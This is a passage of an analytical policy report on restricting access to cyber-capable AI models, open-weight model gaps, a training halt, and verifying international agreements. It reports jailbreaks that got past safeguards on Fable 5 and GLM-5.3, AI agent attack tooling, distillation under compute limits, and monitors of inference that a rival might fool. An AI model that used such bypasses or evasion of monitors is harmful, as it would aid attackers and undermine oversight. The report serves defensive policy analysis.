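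A worldwide halt would do much more, but it might not stop distillation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves training runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored. That is enough computation to train a large model on about 17 billion tokens. If the "billions of tokens" in the US advisory means only a few billion, any one company's share would fit under this limit. The resulting model might not match the original, but it could be more useful for attacks than the open-weight model it was built from. A halt agreement could ban training on a restricted model's answers at any scale, though inspectors would struggle to detect a small run.

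Open-weight models could also become more dangerous without any change to their weights, because attackers can improve the software around them just as defenders can. This had already begun in the summer of 2026.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to attack software built around AI agents and originally meant for authorised testing, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency says this software searches more thoroughly than human attackers, works faster and costs little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

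Three weeks earlier, Martin reported British officials as saying that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers were mainly using AI to exploit old weaknesses. The November report supports this explanation, because none of the weaknesses the NCSC saw was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

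Artex, the tool that got the most attention, can direct almost any language model through an intrusion. The FBI says attackers in some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the FBI's alert, which describes thefts from South Korean financial institutions of personal information on about 67,000 people. In another case, attackers who had compromised a backup service tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. The FBI does not say in the alert how many of those attempts worked.

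Artex can use Claude or GPT, but attackers mostly chose Chinese models. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the installations attackers controlled, because these models were capable and fairly cheap and did not visibly resist requests presented as penetration testing. The FBI can only examine installations that somebody has found, so careful attackers may use different models. Still, its findings agree with those of CrowdStrike and the NCSC.

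Artex's developer withdrew it on October 8, after attackers had begun to use it, but copies kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 installations visible on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some installations belong to researchers and legitimate testers. Copies of an open-weight model would probably also keep spreading if its developer tried to withdraw it.

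On this evidence, open-weight models mattered most that autumn, and resold access was also important. None of these reports attributes an attack to a leaked copy of a restricted model or to unauthorised use of one. The attackers had little need for a restricted model because a cheap one could find their victims' weaknesses. Keeping Mythos away from such attackers would not have protected those victims, who would have gained more from existing patches, better passwords and help with their settings. A public model could have provided some of this.

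Leaks still matter. The attacks that the NCSC saw were noisy enough to detect easily, while a foreign intelligence agency with stolen weights would try to stay hidden. It would also have different targets, such as a well-defended bank or power grid, which might withstand DeepSeek but not a model that can break into a network like AISI's Zero Energy. Leaks and thefts are the greater danger to organisations like these, so a developer has good reason to guard its strongest model strictly even while cheap models cause most of the visible damage.

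### How many users to admit

Each organisation that joins a programme can find and repair more flaws, but its staff might misuse the model, or someone might steal its accounts. According to Just Security, the Trump administration fought Anthropic's plan in the spring of 2026 to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking its access. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations over *t* years is 1 − 0.999<sup>*nt*</sup>. The 0.1% is invented, but the pattern would be similar with other small numbers:

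| Organisations | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A programme with thousands of members should therefore expect leaks and plan for them. OpenAI wants to admit thousands of defenders, and it can still make a good case for this if each leak is small and short. The harm depends on how long attackers have the model and what they can do with it. If the developer detects leaks in one week instead of two, it can admit twice as many organisations with the same expected amount of unauthorised use. It can also give most members a version with stricter safeguards, so that a typical leak is less useful to an attacker.

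If the model stays on the developer's servers, the risk of stolen weights depends much less on the number of customers than on how many data centres hold a copy and how many employees can reach it. A developer could give a thousand hospitals access without making a new copy, whereas giving the weights themselves to ten hospitals would add ten places from which a thief could take a permanent copy.

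The benefit of adding a member also varies. The maker of an operating system can protect a billion people with one patch, while one more small testing firm may only find flaws that others have already reported. A small water utility can get much of the help it needs from a provider that already has access, so the developer has no new account to protect.

The Mythos incident showed that the count of users has to include the developer's own suppliers. In a long halt, the risk of a leak also builds up over time. On the numbers above, 200 organisations with access for five years are as likely to leak it as 1,000 organisations with access for one year. A leak in the fifth year would probably do less harm than one in the first, but only if defenders had written patches for the vulnerabilities the model can find and operators had installed them.

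## How long the defenders' lead lasts, with and without a halt

The defenders' lead ends when attackers become about as capable as vetted defenders. This is hard to observe because attackers rarely reveal which models they use, so researchers instead measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind overall. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October.

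### Measuring the gap

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open-weight model appeared in the next month, so by December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days.

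Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Two government institutes tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, over the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short tasks and on long simulated attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2's general and cyber abilities separately.

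| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 in December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 |

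### Why the figures differ

The difference between three months and six to seven months partly reflects one company's decision. Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall leader, before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Another developer might not do the same. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest that open-weight models don't always lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability.

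The gap also depends on which cyber skill a test measures. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai caught up with Anthropic's June model on CyberGym in about two months, but tests like CyberGym no longer separate the best models well.

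AISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2. On short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI tested fewer long attacks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence.

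Developers can tune a model to perform well on published tests, and the answers sometimes end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. Public tests may therefore understate the defenders' lead. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models, but this lengthens the defenders' lead only if vetted defenders can use those models.

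Defenders had such a lead with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to vetted partners on April 7. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had "now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, whose weights were released in late August. By their judgement, the lead lasted just under five months. It may have lasted longer if Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release, because that would put the model at the level of closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

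Simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, and never worked against the protected Claude models they tested. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but others can easily check their findings. If they get the same result, GLM-5.3's safeguards would delay an attacker very little.

Price matters too, because a cheaper model lets attackers make more attempts. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

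### The defender's window

On August 17, shortly before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Brockman argued that defenders had limited time to act. Other companies had already released open-weight models with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the frontier, and he expected the next such model to accelerate attacks significantly. He urged organisations to check internet-facing systems and sensitive data immediately, work through known flaws, and have AI agents review new code before adding it.

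OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* defines the window as the head start that frontier models give defenders over attackers who use open-weight models. OpenAI also counts defenders' access to their own code as an advantage. When the code is private, that advantage outlasts the window.

Brockman's company sells the tools he recommends, but AISI doesn't, and it also describes the gap as a short time for defenders to prepare. Later evidence supports his concern about GLM-5.3. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It produced working exploits for six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could have read a person's files and stolen their login cookies if they just opened a malicious web page.

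The published fixes showed where these flaws were, so GLM-5.3 didn't have to find them from scratch. The defenders' lead can therefore be shorter than the gap between models.

In AISI's tests in summer 2026, the best open-weight model it had tried performed at the level of closed models from before Mythos Preview. It was therefore premature for Uren (2026) to argue in June that advances in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos "moot". By September the argument was much stronger for Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that restricting the next, more capable model would be pointless.

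### How a halt changes the lead

Researchers made all these measurements while AI training continued, so their implications for a halt are a matter of reasoning.

If training continues, each stronger model can renew the lead. OpenAI was preparing to give selected organisations GPT-6 Astra at about the time that, by Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6 Cyber. But each model also finds new flaws, which defenders have to repair before attackers catch up again. If open-weight models are six months behind and vetted defenders get a stronger model every three months, defenders will always have the new flaws found by two models to deal with before attackers can find them too.

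The renewed lead may not be as long as the last one. AISI measured a gap in cyber capabilities of six to ten months through most of 2025, but only four to seven months in summer 2026. The overall gap grew slightly, from an average of about three months in October 2025 to four months for January to May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

If only some developers stop training, the lead isn't renewed and the others catch up. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped training and China continued at the same pace, Chinese developers would match the best American models after about seven months and then overtake them. Catching up might take longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, because they would have no stronger American model to learn from.

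If the Chinese developers publish their weights, American defenders can download the same models as attackers, and neither group has a lead. Z.ai's public record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects suggests that defenders could still benefit. If the developers keep the weights private, they or their government may have a capability that American defenders lack.

Something like a partial halt was already under way in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that some American companies were delaying releases over security risks while Chinese ones kept improving their open-weight models' cyber skills. Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 for only two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is enough time to find flaws, but not for most maintainers to release patches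 and for users to install them.

A halt by one company would shorten the lead less, because vetted defenders could switch to a rival's model. Anthropic's six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead, or about a fifth of a six- to seven-month one, but it would shorten the lead by that much only if it held up every stronger model vetted defenders could otherwise have used.

For an international agreement that some countries haven't joined, Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. The recommendation is meant for cases where an outsider suddenly gets enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far also took about four months. Defenders could treat such a notice as a warning that their lead may soon end and use the time to install outstanding patches.

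If every country observes the halt, the lead lasts until attackers steal a restricted model or someone trains an equivalent in a permitted run, perhaps using better algorithms. Raschka's measure would become misleading during such a halt. After two years without new models, it would put Kimi K3.1 Pro more than 800 days behind, even though the gap in ability would not have changed.

A measure of ability would be more useful. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its general index between January and May 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. During a worldwide halt, how long the lead lasted would depend on how soon attackers could close a gap of that size without a prohibited training run.

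Post-training might close part of the gap. Maier says Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to use the same base model as Kimi K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning, and eWeek reports that GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during post-training. Both developers therefore made large gains, possibly without training a new base model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would limit post-training, but the open-weight base models that exist when a halt begins might still have a lot of room for improvement.

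### How better algorithms weaken a training limit

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as researchers learn to get more from each operation. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a training run at the same limit would match one that used 9 times as much computing at the start of the period if the lower rate held, and 3,600 times as much if the higher rate held.

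Let *C* be the number of operations that went into the best restricted model, *L* the limit and *g* the yearly improvement. A run at the limit can produce an equally capable model after

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln(*g*) years.

Suppose the restricted model took 10^26 operations, an invented figure. Under the draft treaty's limits, the time until a permitted run could match the model would be:

| Yearly improvement | Largest permitted run (10^24) | Largest unmonitored run (10^22) |
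|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The unmonitored runs matter more for attackers because inspectors could block a larger run or require the developer to keep the model private, while anyone with a few permitted chips could attempt a small one. Defenders would have a little over two years before this became possible at the fastest rate of algorithmic improvement, and more than eight at the slowest. Nobody can therefore promise defenders a particular lead from a worldwide halt without knowing how fast algorithms will improve during it.

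The rate would probably fall during a halt. The estimates come from years when researchers could share ideas freely and test them in large training runs, and the draft treaty would restrict both. The estimates also cover AI ability in general, so progress in cyber skills could be faster or slower. A developer would need good data and experienced staff as well as an efficient algorithm, so most criminals would take longer than the table shows.

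Governments could also lower the limit as algorithms improve. But a lower limit would ban more harmless training, including some that defenders might want for their own tools, and would require inspectors to monitor more chips. Barnett warns that limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

For this reason, Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. These are hard to enforce, but relatively few people can advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. The restrictions would be much less effective if existing AI models could do the research themselves. A halt that lets defenders run powerful models would then have to keep other users from using the same models to develop better algorithms.

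### Lead time and repair speed

A longer lead helps only as far as defenders use it to make repairs. As an illustration, suppose a restricted model can find *B* flaws, and defenders can ever repair at most a share *m* of them, because some are in devices that nobody supports any more. If defenders repair a constant fraction of the remaining repairable flaws each month, the number repaired after *t* months is

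*B* × *m* × (1 − e<sup>−*t*/*τ*</sup>).

Here *τ* (the Greek letter tau) measures how slowly repair proceeds. After *τ* months, defenders have repaired about 63% of the flaws they can ever repair. With 10,000 flaws and *m* = 0.9, the results are:

| Length of lead | Fast repair (*τ* = 3 months) | Medium repair (*τ* = 6 months) | Slow repair (*τ* = 12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5,690 | 3,540 | 1,990 |
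| 7 months | 8,130 | 6,200 | 3,980 |
| 24 months | 9,000 | 8,840 | 7,780 |

The 3-month and 7-month rows roughly match the measured gaps, and the 24-month row represents a worldwide halt that holds for two years. All the other inputs are invented.

In this formula, doubling *τ* has the same effect as halving the lead. Defenders with *τ* = 12 months need a 6-month lead to repair the 3,540 flaws that defenders with *τ* = 6 months repair in 3 months. At medium speed, extending the lead from 7 to 24 months adds about 2,640 repairs. Repairing twice as fast within the original 7 months adds about 1,930, almost three-quarters as many, and doesn't require a halt.

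A long halt helps defenders more if they repair slowly. With *τ* = 12 months, extending the lead from 7 to 24 months nearly doubles the number of repairs. With *τ* = 3 months, the same extension adds only about 870 repairs, because defenders are already close to the maximum of 9,000 by month 7. Once they reach the maximum, more time doesn't help unless operators replace the devices that can't be repaired, which would raise *m*.

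Real values of *τ* probably vary widely. Few organisations could match OpenAI, which put more than 250 people on a security sprint covering its own systems and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Open-source maintainers had patched at most 39% of the flaws in Anthropic's early reports more than five months later, which implies that *τ* is at least nine months if nine in ten of those flaws can be patched. During its sprint, OpenAI also found that some patches engineers had accepted weren't yet running on all its systems, so the count of repairs should include only installed patches.

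The formula leaves out new code, which adds flaws while defenders repair old ones. It also counts every flaw equally. If defenders fix the most dangerous ones first, a three-month lead may prevent much more than 35% of the possible damage. But an attacker may need only one remaining flaw to break into a particular organisation.

Attackers already know about some flaws, and the defenders' lead gives no protection against attacks on these until a patch is installed. Flaws that nobody else can find pose only a future risk. Defenders should therefore patch flaws that attackers are already using before they work through a restricted model's list, even if the model rates its own findings as more severe.

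The formula also assumes that defenders repair more flaws per month when the backlog is larger. But the steady pace of patching in Anthropic's scan suggests that volunteer maintainers may repair a fixed number each month. If so, each extra month of lead adds the same number of repairs until the backlog is gone, and the table understates the value of a long lead relative to a short one.

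## Who decides on access, and what rival states would accept

A government can take a model away from defenders without stopping any training. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days.

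### The June withdrawal

Commerce gave no details of its security concern in the letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

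Anthropic had an interest in that result, but many security professionals agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed the letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes their complaint that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

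The letter's two main points are in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do what Amazon had flagged, defenders who lost Fable 5 could use those models instead. The vetted Glasswing partners, who had Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, probably lost more. Stamos himself said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. But Anthropic said its other models would stay available. That appears to include the older Mythos Preview, so the partners may have lost only their newest tool.

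Nobody appears to have measured how much defensive work the withdrawal prevented. Open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a few weeks with fewer new findings probably didn't delay many of their patches. A team responding to a break-in could have suffered much more.

To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but has the lasting drawback of stopping more harmless coding and debugging requests. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

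The government restored access in stages. On June 26 it let organisations named in an annex to a second letter use Mythos 5. The controls stayed in place for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the approved organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other American and foreign Glasswing partners. Anthropic had chosen those partners, but officials now decided when each could regain access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

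The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used a private notice to a single company, a tool it often uses to restrict chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this notice's breadth unprecedented. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit was filed on June 23, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 a week later. Even a strong legal case may therefore take too long to help a defender who needs a model immediately.

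A training halt that expressly permitted inference would not have prevented any of this, because Commerce acted under export law. Governments that want defenders to keep their models during a halt would also need to limit how officials can withdraw them. They could, for instance, require written reasons and let vetted users continue while a court or panel reviews the order. This is an inference from the June case, and none of the parties proposed it.

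### Early access for the US government

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

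A thirty-day wait takes up between a seventh and a quarter of a four-to-seven-month lead for defenders. It doesn't delay them if the developer would have spent the month on its own tests anyway. The wait would also matter less during a worldwide halt, because each finished model would go through it only once, at a time when few rivals could train an equivalent.

Critics on the left and right think the voluntary framework works as a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June order against Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer.

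Their best evidence is the release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI launched it broadly after the administration reportedly gave its approval in July. OpenAI accepted the arrangement for this launch but opposed making it the normal way to release models, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Reddy observes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks of the order.

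Before the withdrawal, Just Security had published the opposite prediction, that courts would immediately block a permit system without a basis in law. But Anthropic complied with its order and OpenAI agreed to a request, so the government got what it wanted without a court ruling. The critics' description fits the events of June and July well. It is harder to judge whether it still fits, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to make it public, as the Center for American Progress notes.

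Few of the critics want to leave these decisions entirely to the companies. The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the restriction. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

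### Companies, governments or an independent body

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a defence think tank in London, asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what someone on the wrong side of the line can do about it. The answers depend on who chooses:

| Who chooses | What they know | Whom they may favour | How a refused applicant can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | How the model behaves and how customers use it | Large customers and business partners | Apply again to the same company |
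| A government | What foreign attackers are doing and which systems the country depends on | Domestic firms, its own agencies and political allies | Go to court, which is slow |
| An independent body | Whatever companies and governments share with it | Established firms that help write its standards | Use an appeals panel, if the founders create one |

An AI company can spot misuse fastest because requests pass through its servers. It knows much less about which pumping stations foreign intelligence agencies are studying. It also has commercial reasons to please some customers. A small firm that it refuses has nobody else to ask.

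A government can correct for some of this. The executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and most of these are poor customers for an AI company. But the order also says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration, gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly give one political party's national committee a new model before an election and refuse the other. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a military contract when it imposed the export controls. The Center accepts that another administration might have imposed the same controls for legitimate reasons.

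An independent body would have to earn the trust of both. RUSI recommends shared definitions of access, published criteria for trusted partners, and established security principles, such as giving each user only the access they need and only for a limited time. Common rules would also help a company resist pressure from its government, since it would no longer negotiate alone. The European Union's AI Office offers a partial model because a published law gives it the power to request and evaluate models, but that power covers the regulator's own testing, not decisions about which hospitals may use a model. RUSI admits that standards bodies work slowly and suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure.

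A government, the company and an independent panel could also share the work, though none of these writers proposes this exact arrangement. The government could identify the most important operators, the company could check applicants and watch for misuse, and the panel could hear appeals. The panel wouldn't need access to the model, only to the criteria, the application and the reasons for refusal. Appeals would matter more during a long halt, because a refused applicant could not count on public models to catch up soon.

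### Firms and countries left outside

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted access concentrates power in a few AI companies and US agencies, and draws money and attention away from repair. It cites a proposed $700 million cut to CISA's 2027 budget. The Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but expects open models to catch up within a year.

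Supporters of restricted access can reply that it also benefits people who don't have access. When Mozilla patches Firefox, every user can install the patch, while a general release would give attackers the same model before the patch existed. This is a good argument for a short restriction, but it is weaker in a worldwide halt, because the companies and agencies that control access could keep that control for years. Access rules could guard against this by admitting more users based on a measure such as the share of known serious flaws that operators have patched.

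Most countries are outside the group. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) described Project Glasswing's named partners as mainly American technology companies and banks, and warned that most governments and central banks could become dependent on US firms for their security. "Middle powers", countries with influence but no leading AI developer, could align themselves with the United States or China in return for access, but Chatham House cautioned that this would not guarantee them the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, the Commerce Department cut off allied users' access along with everyone else's.

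Chatham House prefers that these countries share information about threats, build joint response teams and bargain as a group with AI companies. RUSI adds that countries that can't rely on American access may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

Patches also protect users in other countries, but only for software that many countries use. A browser patch protects a ministry in Nairobi as well as a bank in New York, but not a tax system that a local contractor wrote for one government. Mosk found that early access widened the security gap between firms in different countries, which also suggests that patches alone don't close it. For systems used in only one country, the AI developer would have to give local defenders access to the model or have someone scan the code for them.

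The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any tiered access. It argues that as many defenders as possible should have the best tools, because defenders can permanently remove a flaw that attackers can only exploit. If a bank and a criminal have the same model, the bank can use it to scan the bank's source code, but the criminal usually can't. R Street also doubts that restricting access keeps much from attackers. On the CyberGym benchmark, the public Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, compared with 83.1% for the restricted Mythos Preview.

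R Street's argument holds for a bank that writes its own software and can patch it the same day. It is weaker where finding flaws is not the main obstacle. Wider access would have sent overstretched open-source maintainers more reports without giving them more time to handle them, and attackers can read open-source code too. CyberGym also understates what the restriction withheld, because Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits.

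### Why a rival state may see a weapon

An international halt also needs the consent of rival states, and they have a reason to object to vetted access in particular. A country's defenders could use a model to find a flaw in a widely used router and report it, and the resulting patch would protect people in rival states too. But the country's intelligence agency could use the same model to find the flaw, keep it secret, and break into a rival's networks.

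A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the best "defensive" model would reach American hackers first. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to work on offensive operations. The NSA also decides which models the executive order covers, and the government can get those models before other defenders do. American negotiators would have similar doubts about any Chinese security team with links to the state.

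A halt would also freeze the gap between American and Chinese models. If that gap is about seven months, as Finke assumes, China could expect to reach today's American level within a year without a halt. Under a halt, China would have to accept weaker models for as long as the agreement lasted, while vetted American teams kept the stronger ones. It might refuse to sign, demand access, or sign and try to steal the weights. None of the halt proposals addresses this problem for security models, so this argument is an inference.

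Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join a pause and that its interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American advantage. There is some evidence that talks are at least possible. Chatham House notes that the American and Chinese leaders agreed at their May 2026 summit to reopen a dialogue on AI safety that had been on hold since 2024, though letting a rival inspect a data centre would be a much bigger step.

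### What each arrangement could verify

The two countries could try to reassure each other in several ways. The comparison below draws on work about verifying AI agreements in general, and its application to vetted access is reasoning:

| Arrangement | What it can verify | What it can't verify | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for defenders in every member state | That each country's defenders can use the model | How the host country uses its own copies | Members' code and unpatched flaws, to whoever runs the servers |
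| A joint testing body | What a model does in agreed tests | How people use it afterwards | Each country's capabilities and perhaps its attack methods |
| A list of models that chips may run | Which model a declared chip is running | Whether a request serves attack or defence | Where the chips are and what work they do |
| Monitored inference | Much of what users ask the model to do | What they do with the answers | Potentially every flaw defenders find |

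**Access for all members** would remove the complaint that only one country benefits. But if the model ran on American servers, Chinese defenders would have to show their code to an American company and trust Washington not to cut them off. Since June 2026, even allies have had reason to doubt that Washington would maintain their access. Giving China the weights would avoid both problems, but nobody could then control or withdraw the model, which would be worse.

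The two countries could instead run the model in a data centre that both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses such facilities for checking declared work without leaking it, and describes them as hard to achieve. A more modest option is for a small joint team to scan software that both countries use and share its findings with the software's makers, so that neither government's own staff would need direct access to the model. Like attack testing as a service, this would keep the number of users low.

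A joint testing body would have to confirm that it was testing the model actually in use, protect both countries' secrets, and make sure its tests measured the right thing. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that run only code both parties have approved and hide the data from both. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

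Even a perfectly secure test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools may bring out more. A country that wants to look harmless has no reason to supply its best ones. The tests could still help decide which models need special rules.

**A list of approved models** could conflict with vetted access. Barnett suggests such a list to confirm that chips run only models that are not dangerous, and a country's best hacking model might well be too dangerous to qualify. The agreement would then need an exception naming the model, the facilities that may run it and perhaps the number of copies.

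To check compliance, inspectors could attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the work the operator had declared. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. If the halt starts in an emergency, that would be a long time for inspectors to wait.

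A simpler method can separate inference from training without examining the work itself. Inspectors would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. Chips that train a large model together across several sites have to keep exchanging updates, while chips that answer questions send out only text. For a one-terabyte model, a full uncompressed update is about as large as 250 million answers of 4 kilobytes each. A limit set above the traffic needed for answers but below the traffic needed for updates would let defenders work and make it very inefficient for the group to join a larger training run. Better compression of updates would weaken the limit. The limit also wouldn't show a rival whether the text contains a patch or an exploit.

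Monitored inference comes closest to answering the rival's main question, but it also exposes the most information. An inspector who reads defenders' requests would see source code, network maps and unpatched flaws. To tell an authorised test from an attack, the inspector would also need to know who owns the target and whether they agreed to the test. A complete register of these permissions would show which systems a country considers worth protecting.

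An automated monitor that both countries had examined could read the requests and report only its alarms. Scher and Thiergart think that AI systems might make such private checks possible if the technology develops favourably. For now, either country could fear that the other had found a way to fool the monitor or to see the requests it reads.

### Copies outside the agreement

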